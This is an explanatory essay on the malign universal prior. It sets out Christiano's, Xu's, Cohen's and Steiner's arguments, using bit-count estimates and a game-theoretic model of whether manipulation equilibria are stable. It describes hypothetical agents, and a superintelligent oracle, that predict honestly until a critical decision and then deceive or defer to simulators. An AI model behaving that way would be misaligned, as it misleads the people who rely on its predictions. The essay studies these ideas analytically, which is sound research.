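# Can everyone trust the universal prior? Equilibria in which no one manipulates anyone else's prior

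## What is the universal prior, and how could anyone manipulate it?

A prior is what an agent believes before seeing any evidence. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is a probability distribution over sequences of data that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives shorter programs more weight. It serves mainly as an idealised standard for learning, because an agent who starts from it will eventually predict any sequence that a program can generate.

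In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior can be manipulated. Some programs simulate whole worlds, and some of those worlds may contain intelligent inhabitants who realise that a program's output depends on what they do. They could then arrange the output to mislead anyone who relies on the prior. An agent who does this is called a manipulator, and an agent who bases its predictions, and therefore its decisions, on the prior is called a target. Christiano's argument raises the question of whether there is a stable state in which everyone can trust the prior, with all targets using it without safeguards and no one manipulating it, either because manipulation takes too many resources or because each agent expects the others to reason as it does.

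### Programs as hypotheses

To define the prior, fix a universal computer $U$, a machine that can run any program, and write programs as strings of 0s and 1s. Choose the format so that no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of $L$ bits then gets the weight $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The probability of a data sequence $x$ is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

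$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-L(p)}$$

Each extra bit in a program is one more coin flip that has to come out right, which halves the program's weight, so short programs dominate the sum. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, $K(x)$, is the length of its shortest description, and $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, according to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

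Suppose only three programs exist. Program A has 3 bits and outputs 010101 and so on forever. Program B has 5 bits and outputs 0101 followed by only 1s. Program C has 4 bits and outputs only 0s. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/16. The first observation is a 0, which fits all three. The second is a 1, which eliminates C. A and B both fit the next two bits, and their weights are still in the ratio 4 to 1, so a target who has seen 0101 expects a 0 next with probability 4/5. If the next bit is 0, B is eliminated too. Evidence eliminates programs but doesn't change the ratios among the weights of those that remain. This also works for chance events, because a program can encode their outcomes in extra bits, one for each fair coin flip.

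The length of the shortest program for a hypothesis depends on the programming language. A translator from one language to another has a fixed size, so switching languages changes that length by at most a constant, and enough data will outweigh the difference. But the constant can be large. There are also many universal priors, one for each universal computer, and a hypothesis that needs a long program on one computer may need only a short one on another.

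Now take a target who uses the prior to predict the signal from a camera. The honest hypothesis is the program that produces these data in the way the target intends to model: it simulates the true physics and reads off the signal at that camera. Let it have 100 bits, a figure chosen only for ease of calculation. Let a rival program of 90 bits output the same data so far. The odds between them are

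$$\frac{2^{-90}}{2^{-100}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of the rival. If these are the only two programs left, the rival holds 1,024/1,025 of the remaining weight, about 99.9%. More data make no difference as long as both programs fit them; a thousand years of agreement leave the odds at 1,024 to 1. On the day the two disagree, the target will be almost sure of whatever the rival outputs.

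### The bound on total error

People trust the universal prior largely because theorems limit how much error it can lead to. Solomonoff proved an early one 14 years after he introduced the prior. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents it as a bound on the total squared distance between the predictions of someone who uses the prior and those of someone who already knows the true distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution sets this bound.

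For data that a single program fully determines, a bound of this kind takes only a few steps. Let the true program have $L$ bits. It never drops out, so $M(x_1 \ldots x_n)$ is at least $2^{-L}$ however large $n$ grows. The probabilities that the prior gives to each bit as it arrives, multiplied together, must therefore also come to at least $2^{-L}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

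$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 M(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) \;\le\; L$$

Each term measures in bits how surprising an observation was. An observed bit adds at least 1 to the sum if the prior gave it a probability of one half or less. If the honest hypothesis is 100 bits long, this can happen at most 100 times in all of history.

The guarantee is strong because a finite total loss forces later losses to become small. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the probability of the wrong next bit falls below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of times $t$. However, a manipulator may need only one of the exceptional times. The critical prediction is the one at which a manipulator, having matched the data so far, departs from the truth. In the example above, the target gives the true bit a probability of 1/1,025 at that point, a surprise of about 10 bits, and the bound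 allows 100. The rival then drops out and the honest hypothesis takes over. The theorem still holds, but the target has already made its decision.

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a later restatement, disagree about this point. One trusts the bound to keep a computable version of the prior reliable when it is restricted to programs below a certain length and running time. Another answers that such bounds are asymptotic or average-case, and that a hypothesis with goals can wait indefinitely before making one false prediction that serves them. The derivation partly supports both positions. The bound holds at every moment, not only in the limit, and covers every error the target will ever make. But it counts errors regardless of their consequences, and it doesn't give a time after which the next prediction is safe.

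### Agents inside a hypothesis

We don't yet have a reason to expect a rival program that is shorter than the honest hypothesis, matches a camera's signal for years, and then goes wrong at a moment that matters. Christiano's post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, offers one, starting with how little code it takes to simulate a world. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Christiano expects that machines with only two to four internal states can probably run rich physical worlds hospitable to life. A program's weight in the universal prior depends on its length and not its running time, so a simulation loses no weight for taking trillions of years.

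Given such a world and enough time, agents with goals will probably evolve somewhere in it and spread. Christiano measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. If a civilisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting some strange plan, specifying that it does adds only about 10 bits to the description. He treats additions of this size as minor, but 10 bits was the rival's entire lead in the example above, so whether they are minor depends on the size of the lead.

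The argument continues that some of these agents will work out their own physics and find that a short program could generate their world. They can then infer that their behaviour already contributes to the universal prior. They still have to guess the output channel, the rule by which the program turns some part of their world into output bits. Christiano supposes that they would list the simplest such rules and place their message wherever those rules would read it, a step that his critics dispute.

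The agents next look for targets. In a passage that *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes, Christiano describes them searching the universes they care about for spots where someone uses the prior to make important decisions. They prefer users whose version of the prior puts a lot of weight on the manipulators' own universe, because there they have the most leverage. They pick one such spot at random, with better odds for the more important ones, and output their best forecast of the data that someone there will observe. (No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so they would have to do this by approximation, and the essay that quotes the passage doubts that they could.)

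This search gives the manipulators their advantage. Besides the laws of physics, the honest hypothesis must contain an address that specifies which planet, which device, when the record starts and how the device encodes what it registers. Singling out one spot among a billion equally eligible ones takes about 30 bits, and a universe has far more than a billion places where a sensor could be. The manipulators' program contains no such address. Its inhabitants work out a list of candidates, which is comparatively short because it includes only places where someone relies on the prior for something important. Christiano calls this restriction the anthropic update, which means conditioning the prior on the data being a sequence that someone uses for an important decision. The manipulators must still divide their weight among the candidates. They gain if this takes fewer bits than the honest hypothesis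 uses for the address, after allowing for any difference in the complexity of the two worlds.

Once these civilisations have chosen a target, they predict accurately, since a single early mistake would eliminate their program. At the critical prediction, they output whatever falsehood moves the target's decision their way. Christiano expects some of the civilisations to keep predicting honestly forever and most to have an agenda. He finds it plausible that the initial weight of such agents exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to a handicap of only 20 to 30 bits. He concludes that they probably make up the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far, wherever someone uses it for a decision that matters. He bases both the weight and the conclusion on judgements of plausibility and does not derive them from the definition of the prior.

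### The shortest route may run through another world

Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He imagines a perverse version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every character of a command ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs any text as ordinary code. The shortest way to write almost any program in the perverse language is therefore to type exec once and give it a normal Python program as text. If the perverse language had a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass it. Similarly, a search for short programs can find ones that work through a different system, with properties that nobody asked for.

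Xu then considers how a program might predict what a particular person will type next. It could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate this one, and output what the person types in their simulation. A universe may well have simpler starting conditions than a single planet, so the program that simulates more can be shorter, though it needs a complicated instruction for finding the person. If the other universe is simpler still, the program that simulates it is the shortest, and that universe's inhabitants control the prediction.

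Xu estimates how short such a program could be using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Hobbyists have written it in as little as 6 bytes, depending on the language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and at most 2 for an output channel, such as reading one cell at long regular intervals. That makes about 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a world that produces agents with goals. The starting pattern is the weak point of the estimate. Ten live cells can start a pattern that grows without limit, but no one has shown that intelligent life can come out of an eight-by-eight square, and Xu offers this as his own guess.

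He also estimates the size of the anthropic update. No method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible sequences, so manipulators cannot predict everything well. But if they care only about the one universe in a million, or in a billion, whose version of the prior favours them, they can concentrate their predictive weight there by the same factor. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, they gain another factor of a thousand, for a total of some 30 to 40 bits. Xu estimates separately that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so even 1,000 bytes to specify a world is small by comparison. This shows only that there is room for manipulators, because the honest hypothesis may also have simple physics, and what matters is the difference in length between it and its rivals.

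Xu describes his conclusion as closer to a claim that at least one such civilisation exists than to a claim about all of them. Most simulated civilisations may be too complex, or have no interest in anyone else's decisions. His conclusion requires only one that is interested and is simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and later switch to falsehood without anyone writing the switch into it. The program contains the physics of a world and an output channel, and the world's inhabitants form the plan to predict well first and mislead later, just as people in this universe plan cathedrals that appear nowhere in the laws of physics. This answers the objection, as stated, that such a program must be longer than one that never switches because it has to contain the switch. However, the inhabitants must still accomplish a good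 deal unaided, and *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists some of what that involves.

Life there has to evolve, because if the program had to spell out intelligence in code, that code could be used to describe the target directly, with no need for a second world. It probably also has to evolve fairly early, because the program must specify when to start reading the output, and a very late date may take many bits to write down. Xu points out, however, that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Most do not, but manipulators could prepare for the dates that do. The inhabitants need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other worlds, and the target's own world must be computable. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but ends with a guess that the universal prior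 is probably not malign in practice.

### What a manipulator changes

A program's inhabitants can manipulate the universal prior by influencing what the program outputs, without altering the prior's formula. They can't change the program's weight, which depends on its length. One of Xu's examples is a program that simulates this universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. By placing iron there or removing it, people could choose which sequences receive that program's weight. The program is long, so its weight is tiny, and a serious manipulator would look for simpler channels that work the same way.

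Let $h$ be the weight of the honest hypothesis and $w$ the weight of a manipulator's program, where both match the data so far, and let the true next bit be 1. If the manipulator's world outputs a 1, both weights support 1 and the target predicts correctly. If it outputs a 0, $w$ supports 0 instead, and the target gives the truth a probability of only $h/(h+w)$, which is 1/1,025 with the figures used earlier. The total weight is the same in both cases. The program determines everything that happens in its world, including what the inhabitants decide, so the values of the universal prior depend partly on their decisions.

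Manipulators have a reason to move $w$ only if somebody relies on the prior, which is wise only if manipulators mostly leave it alone. In game theory, a best response is a choice that serves an agent's goals at least as well as any other available choice, given what everyone else does. For instance, if no target uses the prior, a potential manipulator's best response is not to try to manipulate it. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each agent, in which every choice is a best response to all the others. No agent can then gain by changing its own choice alone, although all of them might gain if they changed together.

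## What exactly would a no-manipulation equilibrium be?

A no-manipulation equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among agents who live in different worlds, each generated by its own program. Each agent chooses whether to manipulate the universal prior. It also chooses whether to make its own predictions with the unfiltered prior or to first apply a filter, a rule that removes or discounts hypotheses containing manipulators. In a no-manipulation equilibrium, all agents use the unfiltered prior, none of them manipulates it, and none would gain by changing either choice.

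A small model helps to tell the possible outcomes apart. It is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. It describes one target at its critical prediction, using these quantities:

- $h$ is the weight of the honest hypothesis.
- $w$ is the weight that one manipulator's program brings to bear on this target, after the manipulator has divided its efforts among all the targets it might address.
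- $N$ is the number of agents who could manipulate, and $n$ is the number who do.
- $V$ is what full control over the targets would be worth to a manipulator, and $c$ is what one attempt costs, in the same units.
- $s$ is the manipulated share of the posterior, the posterior being what remains of the prior once the evidence has eliminated the programs that don't fit.

The share follows from the weights:

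$$s = \frac{nw}{h + nw}$$

An agent who refrains from manipulation adds nothing to either side, because its world's output doesn't resemble the target's data and so its program was ruled out long ago. The model also favors manipulators by assuming that they all have the same weight and push for the same falsehood. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that manipulators with opposing goals would cancel each other out. Mark Xu replies there that agents with different values also care about different decisions, so only a few may compete over any one decision.

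In the running example, $h/w = 1{,}024$ and $N = 1{,}048{,}576$. One manipulator's program is 10 bits longer than the honest hypothesis and can do little by itself, but all the manipulators together outweigh the honest hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. These figures make the arithmetic easy, and nobody knows the real ones. A reviewer of Xu's post complains about this gap. The reviewer says the central questions are how many worlds with goal-directed inhabitants there are among programs up to some length, and how many users of the prior there are among programs up to some other length. The post doesn't estimate either number, and neither do the counterarguments it discusses.

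### Four possible outcomes

A no-manipulation equilibrium requires that nobody manipulates and nobody filters their prior. Both $n$ and $s$ are then zero, and a target who reaches an important decision can take the prior's prediction at face value.

Alternatively, agents may manipulate and targets may believe them. If all $N$ agents in the example manipulate, $s$ is 1,024/1,025, and the target is almost certain of a falsehood. Even a careful target could make this mistake. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent oracle that makes important predictions. The oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle in its position take few resources to make. For each such moment in the real world there could be millions in simulations, so it concludes that it is probably in one of them. It has seen no intervention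 by the simulators, but it doesn't conclude that none will come. A target that reasons this way can shift its predictions towards what simulators would do, even if no one has deceived it about the evidence so far.

Targets may also filter the manipulation out. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suspects that malign priors are more a problem of decision theory than of knowledge, and imagines a target who refuses to do what the simulators in some very simple world want. This refusal leaves the target's probabilities unchanged, so it isn't strictly a filter, but the manipulator still spends $c$ and gains nothing, just as it would with a filter.

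The remaining possibility is a mixture, in which some agents manipulate and others refrain, or some targets filter and others don't. One reason to expect a mixture is that the incentives form a cycle. If no one manipulates and manipulation takes few enough resources, some agent will be tempted to start. When manipulation is common, targets look for a filter. If the filter works, manipulators stop because they are wasting their resources, and targets then have no reason to keep spending resources on filtering. Tax evasion and tax audits follow the same cycle, which usually results in some of each.

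A mixture can also come from agents who choose at random. Xu supposes that 100 worlds of equal influence want different things from the same decision. Each could exert its influence with probability 1%, which would give it a hundredth of the resources at stake on average. If the resources are vast, that may still be worthwhile. Programs encode chance outcomes in extra bits, so a world that manipulates with probability 1% has about 1% of its weight on manipulation. The randomness therefore doesn't help the target, because the 100 worlds together put as much weight on manipulation as a single world that always manipulates.

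A no-manipulation equilibrium therefore requires more than an absence of manipulation. Xu describes a state in which nobody manipulates because nobody uses the prior. People in this universe might judge the prior to be malign and refuse to base decisions on it. Their reasoning is some evidence of how agents elsewhere reason, so those agents might refuse too, and then no world would spend resources on influencing the prior. This state fails the definition because the agents no longer use the prior. It also looks fragile. Xu points out that it breaks down if some worlds don't notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. Even a target who noticed the danger would gain by using the prior again if they were sure that everyone else had stopped manipulating.

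### One deviator, or one in a thousand

Stability can mean two things here. A state is unilaterally stable if no agent gains by deviating alone (the Nash condition). It is robust if the prior stays reliable even when a small fraction of the agents manipulate it anyway, perhaps because they have made a mistake, have unusual goals or need unusually few resources to do it.

Universal restraint is unilaterally stable if no agent would gain by manipulating while everyone else refrains. A lone manipulator would hold 1/1,025 of the posterior, or about 0.1%. If its influence is proportional to its share, it gains only when $V$ is more than 1,025 times $c$. Below that ratio, restraint is stable. Whatever the ratio, a lone manipulator would have little effect on the target.

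Robustness depends on how quickly $s$ grows as more agents join in:

| Agents who manipulate | Fraction of all agents | Manipulated share $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,049 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 10,486 | 1% | 91% |
| 1,048,576 | 100% | 99.9% |

If only 0.1% of the agents manipulate, the target gives the truth and the falsehood about equal probability. If 1% do, the target is 91% sure of the falsehood. In the previous section, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a civilisation adopts some strange plan added only about 10 bits to its description, but in this example the same chance is enough to make the prior unreliable.

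Paul Christiano proposed a general version of this test in an exchange with a critic of his argument. Suppose that the manipulators are together $X$ bits simpler than the honest hypothesis, meaning that their combined weight is $2^X$ times as large. Anyone who thinks that the honest hypothesis will prevail must then explain why the manipulators would hold back even when they need to act in only $2^{-X}$ of worlds. The model gives the same threshold. Let $q = n/N$ be the fraction who manipulate, and let $2^X = Nw/h$. Then

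$$s = \frac{q \cdot 2^X}{1 + q \cdot 2^X}$$

which is exactly one half when $q = 2^{-X}$. In the running example $X$ is 10, so the threshold is one agent in 1,024. If $X$ were 30, it would be about one in a billion. And one half is a lenient standard, since few people would stake an important decision on a prior with an even chance of misleading them. To keep $s$ below 1%, the fraction who manipulate has to be about a hundred times smaller than the threshold, so in the example no more than 10 of the million or so agents can manipulate.

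The critic objected that acting in only a small fraction of worlds reduces the benefit along with the resources used. Someone who finds a pair of shoes too expensive at \$100 could buy them with a probability of 1% and spend \$1 on average, but would get the shoes only one time in a hundred. Christiano answered that influence is not proportional to weight. Manipulators with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis hold 99.9% of the posterior. If they halve their chance of acting, they still hold 99.8%.

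Each of them is right about a different part of the curve. A lone manipulator in the example who acts half as often gets almost exactly half the influence, as with the shoes, so randomising gives nobody an extra reason to be the first to manipulate when everyone else is refraining. But if all $N$ agents are already manipulating, they can cut their efforts by nine tenths and keep 99% of the posterior. Christiano's point therefore implies that established manipulation takes little effort to maintain, and that a target gains little from a reduction in manipulation unless it nearly stops.

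Universal restraint can thus be unilaterally stable without being robust. Suppose that $V$ is 500 times $c$ for nearly everyone, so that nearly everyone prefers to refrain, but one agent in a thousand cares so much about other worlds that it manipulates regardless. No ordinary agent has a reason to change its behaviour, which satisfies a textbook definition of equilibrium for those agents, but half the posterior is false and the prior is unusable. Conversely, if there were only 10 possible manipulators and each gained by trying, restraint would collapse, but $s$ would never exceed 1%, which a target can tolerate.

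### Why the roles are unequal

So far all agents have had the same weight, but real agents' weights would differ because their programs differ in length. Xu argues that for any given version of the prior, one simple world may hold most of the influence. If we add to the running example one agent whose program is 20 bits shorter than the others, it weighs as much as the other million combined. If it alone manipulates, $s$ is again 99.9%. If instead every agent's program is 30 bits longer than in the example, $s$ is only about one in a million even when all of them manipulate.

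The robustness test therefore has to measure the fraction of the weight that belongs to manipulators, because counting manipulators can be badly misleading. Agents in complex worlds have little to gain from manipulation, so it is easy to get them to refrain, but their restraint protects almost nobody. The equilibrium depends on a few agents in simple worlds, who would give up real influence by refraining.

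Those same agents have less to fear from manipulation. The honest hypothesis for an agent in a simple world begins with short physical laws, so it starts with more weight than the honest hypothesis for an agent in a complex one, as long as their sensors are equally hard to locate. Agents in simple worlds are therefore well placed to manipulate others and relatively hard to manipulate, while agents in complex worlds are mostly targets. Under universal restraint, each agent gives up some influence and gets a reliable prior in return. This would resemble a fair exchange if everyone could manipulate and be manipulated to the same degree, but agents in simple worlds have to give up the most influence and gain the least from others' restraint.

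Xu expects that agents in worlds with a lot of computing power might find it fairly easy to predict how agents in simpler worlds will use the prior. In the model, this lowers $c$ and leaves $w$ unchanged. However, abundant computing power can also make an agent a better target. Xu suggests that people in such a world might be able to base decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovers it, before anyone has considered that it might be malign.

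An agent's role also varies from one target to another, because targets may define their priors on different universal computers. In a story by Christiano, a civilisation finds that a Turing machine with 22 states may describe its entire physics. It has also simulated huge numbers of other civilisations and learned that perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to Turing machines. Those civilisations are its natural targets, because its program is short on their computers and may be much longer on others. No world is the simplest on every computer, which restores a little of the symmetry. Two civilisations could each strongly manipulate some targets and be an easy target for somebody else.

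The roles can also change, because manipulators who gain control of a target's world can use it to manipulate further targets. Xu calls this recursion. It could let a small group of manipulators grow, which would be bad for robustness. But a world that was mostly a target is usually complex and has little weight of its own, so capturing it adds little to the manipulators' share. Xu concludes that the cumulative effect might be quite strong or might amount to nothing.

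## How much influence could a manipulator have?

The model in the previous section doesn't specify how a manipulator's weight $w$ compares with the weight $h$ of the honest hypothesis. If $w$ is small enough, even all the manipulators together can't mislead a target. Then nobody gains by trying, and a no-manipulation equilibrium exists without anyone having to hold back. Michael Cohen, the critic who compared randomised manipulation to buying a pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, defended a view of this kind in 2021. His side of a long debate with Christiano appears in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*.

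### A tape that nobody inside can read

Cohen separates a simulated world's physics from its output channel. He pictures the program as a Turing machine with several tapes. The machine simulates the world on its work tapes and writes its output on another tape that it can never read, so nothing on the output tape affects the world. The inhabitants can discover their physics by experiment, but they can't find out that way which features of their world reach the output.

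To show how much the inhabitants don't know, Cohen gives the example of a machine with 10 internal states, two work tapes and one input tape. It can be in 80 situations, because each state can occur with any of eight combinations of 0s and 1s under the tape heads. In each situation the machine may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, so inhabitants who have worked out everything else still face $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $2^{127}$. If these are all equally likely, a guess is right with probability $2^{-127}$, however intelligent the person guessing. The inhabitants may notice that state 7 organises most of their world, but they can't infer from this whether the machine writes output in state 7. Cohen therefore thinks it would be pointless to build a beacon, a conspicuous structure meant for the output channel to pick up.

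He also doubts that they would want to. If someone is running their program to predict data, the output must have matched the data so far, or the run would have stopped. The inhabitants are then safest changing nothing, since a deliberate false prediction would end the run. Most simple programs would also start writing output long before life evolves, and a program that waits for a civilisation needs extra code to recognise one. If the output came from a simple, remote corner of the world, a much shorter program could probably produce it without simulating the rest. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to come from the complicated parts of their world that everybody cares about, which a few enthusiasts couldn't rearrange on their own.

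Christiano replies that nobody has to run the program, because the universal prior is a mathematical object and a target can reason about it without simulating anyone. The same inhabitants also appear in many programs that share their physics but differ in their output channels. They can't affect the programs whose output has already gone wrong, but they can aim at channels that haven't started yet, such as one that begins at a very late date or after an event that never happens naturally. We need decision theory, not a count of bits, to decide whether agents have a reason to act because someone might reason about them.

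Cohen also pointed out that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0 there, so the inhabitants can't know which bit they are sending. Christiano answers that this halves the weight of both the manipulators and the honest hypothesis, so their ratio is unchanged. The symmetry also doesn't make manipulators push the target the wrong way by accident. Suppose the target has seen 0100 and the manipulators want it to expect a 1. They send 01001 as light pulses, one colour for 0 and another for 1. If the channel reads the colours the other way round, it outputs 10110. That differs from the target's data at the first bit, so the program gets no weight in the target's prediction.

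### A beacon against a camera

Christiano's main reply is that manipulators can succeed without knowing the output channel, as long as they reach more of the possible channels than an ordinary camera does. The honest hypothesis also needs an output channel, which has to read a device whose builders knew nothing about the program that generates their world.

He illustrates this with two figures, the first of which he calls arbitrary. Suppose that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of all the ways to add an output channel to a given physics would read one particular camera on Earth. Suppose that a fraction $2^{-600}$ would read the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. Both are tiny, but the second is larger by a factor of

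$$\frac{2^{-600}}{2^{-1000}} = 2^{400} \approx 10^{120}$$

A 400-bit advantage would outweigh almost any other consideration in the dispute. The figures are what the manipulators would gain if deliberate signals are that much easier to read, and Christiano doesn't derive either of them.

His reason for expecting a large difference is clearest in Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells from the first section. If someone in that world stored camera data on a hard drive, the data would be the magnetisation of small regions of a moving object, and each region would be a complicated pattern of many cells. An output channel would have to find the drive, follow it and decode it. A civilisation that knew its physics could instead write the same data into a single cell, one bit per time step. It could use the region where the world's first live cells were, which a short program can refer to. It could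 also store many copies in many formats, so that many different channels would find one.

Other methods include sending the data out to infinity at unprecedented energies, arranging star-sized clumps of matter, and building a quadrillion cameras. The civilisation would never learn whether any of these methods had worked. Christiano still expects it to use many at once, because many would take few resources.

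He acknowledges two advantages of the ordinary camera. It exists earlier in history, and its world contains fewer other interesting things, so a rule such as "find something interesting and read it" is more likely to select it. He thinks both effects are small. He challenges Cohen to name any plausible rule that reads a camera, and expects to be able to describe a simpler one that reads something the manipulators control.

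Christiano then accepted Cohen's limit on how well anyone can guess an unknown channel, but denied that it favours the camera, which depends on the same unknown channel. Cohen withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are in a state of maximum uncertainty. They know that the output is probably simple to describe given their physics, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world makes that string more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this gave them very little control. From then on, they agreed that some control was possible, and their dispute over channels was about how many bits it is worth.

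### Cohen's estimates in bits

Cohen thinks that comparing a beacon with a camera leaves out the bits manipulators need to single out a target. Manipulators who control a channel still divide their weight among all their targets, so to mislead someone who relies on one camera on Earth, they have to single out that camera as well. The anthropic update saves them bits here, but a program with no inhabitants could make the same update. This "direct program" would search possible worlds for data that someone uses for an important decision, and output those data in proportion to their weight in the universal prior. It has the same advantage as the manipulators but never starts outputting false data.

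Both then pay the same price to single out the camera among all the important data, so that price cancels. What remains is the cost of getting agents to send such data and then deceive, compared with the cost of writing the direct program. Cohen estimated each part:

| What the program must specify | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
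| The agents guess a channel they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for manipulators** | **96** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | 18–100 |

Cohen thought each range had a 50% chance of containing his estimate after another hour's thought. With the point estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it outweighs the manipulators by about $7 \times 10^{19}$ to 1. He describes the ranges as fairly correlated. If every value is at the low end of its range, the totals are 47 bits for the manipulators and 18 for the direct program. If every value is at the high end, they are 277 and 100, so the direct program is well ahead in both cases. The manipulators outweigh it only if the errors in the point estimates favour them by more than 66 bits in total, for instance if the direct program takes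 100 bits and the estimates for the manipulators are right.

The last two estimates for the manipulators add up to 20 bits, so about one civilisation in a million decides to influence the prior and mislead its users. Christiano finds this surprisingly low but not indefensible, and says it depends on how many resources the attempt takes. He also sees no reason to count the two decisions separately, since a civilisation that wants to influence predictions would presumably make both. Cohen separates them because he thinks 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output would do it to survive. Those civilisations would believe that their world ends if the output is wrong, so they would never deceive anyone.

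Christiano then asked whether the third estimate referred to the simplest channel that an advanced civilisation could control with modest resources. Cohen answered that the civilisation must succeed in controlling it, so the channel has to read the message as the senders expect. But he lowered his estimate from 40 bits to 25, which brings the manipulators' total to 81 bits and the gap to 51.

Christiano's stronger reply is that the manipulators can also use a search program. It could search many worlds for patterns that only someone trying to influence the prior would build, and output the message it finds there, instead of waiting for agents to emerge in one particular world and guess its channel. This would replace the first three items in the table. It could also remove most of the fourth, because a world with such a pattern already contains agents who decided to send a message. Christiano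 thinks it is extremely likely that some such pattern is easier to specify than "data that someone uses for an important decision". He suggests the sequence that appears most often in a world, or whatever looks strangest by some simple measure.

Cohen agreed that a search for beacons would save a lot, but said the program also needs rules for combining several beacons, or choosing among them, and for turning their physical form into bits. A narrower category also isn't necessarily harder to specify. For example, a program that looks for prime numbers is probably simpler than one that looks for numbers with fewer than six factors. His first impression was that the programs for the two kinds of search differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

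If all 15 bits favour the beacon search, it takes 15 bits and the direct program takes 30. With the two decisions added, the manipulators need 35 bits and are 5 behind, which gives them about 3% of the combined weight. If the search also makes the fourth item unnecessary, they need 20 bits and are 10 ahead, a ratio of 1,024 to 1 in their favour, as in the running example. Cohen didn't endorse this calculation, but it uses only his numbers and the savings that Christiano proposed. The manipulators can therefore go from 66 bits behind at the start of the dispute to 10 bits ahead without anyone making an extravagant assumption.

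The gap is nearly the same for every target because both programs choose from the same pool of important data. Christiano therefore concludes that if controlled channels are simpler, manipulators dominate every important prediction. If the direct program is simpler, they can at best concentrate on a small part of the pool. Manipulators who are 7 bits behind could catch up by aiming at only one target in 128. But if other groups each aim at different targets, together they could cover the whole pool, and the reliability of the prior would depend on their combined weight.

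### How rare are the prior's users?

Charlie Steiner estimated manipulators' influence in a 2022 post, which the index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as a variation on Christiano's argument. He had expected the prior to be safe because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple worlds to manipulate them. After doing the calculation, he was about 85% confident that the prior was not safe.

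He starts with the data an honest hypothesis has to explain. Someone who receives 10 million bits of sensory data a second for 80 years accumulates about $10^{16}$ bits. The Earth has about $10^{51}$ electrons, so a program that lists their states would be vastly longer than a plain copy of the data. A program that simulates the whole universe from its laws could be much shorter, with perhaps a few hundred bits for the laws. It then has to describe the kind of observer, which may take a few thousand bits for a simple computer, and pick out the right one among all the observers of that kind.

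The manipulators' program has corresponding parts. It simulates a world, finds a location that its inhabitants would consider an obvious place for a message, and reads what they wrote there. Steiner here assumes the step that Cohen disputes. He thinks the two worlds are probably about equally complex and that the rules for reading the data slightly favour the manipulators. Most of the difference comes from the last part, where the honest hypothesis must pick one observer out of all similar observers, while the manipulators pick one user of the universal prior out of all its users in all worlds.

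For example, suppose that picking one observer from a universe takes 1,000 bits and specifying the universe itself takes 300. (These numbers are not Steiner's.) If only one observer ever uses the prior, the manipulators can find that person just by specifying the universe, which takes 300 bits and puts them 700 bits ahead. If every observer uses it, they must also pick out the right one, which brings the total to 1,300 bits and puts them 300 behind. They are still behind if only one observer in a billion uses it, because that saves them only 30 bits.

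So each ordinary target is safer when many people use the prior. A no-manipulation equilibrium requires everyone to use it, and Steiner thinks an ordinary use is probably safe under that condition. But unusual users don't get this protection. The first person in a universe to rely on the prior for a crucial decision has a short description however many people do so later, and Steiner concludes that this person can't trust the prior. The danger is greater if they have never heard of the argument and will predictably believe what they see.

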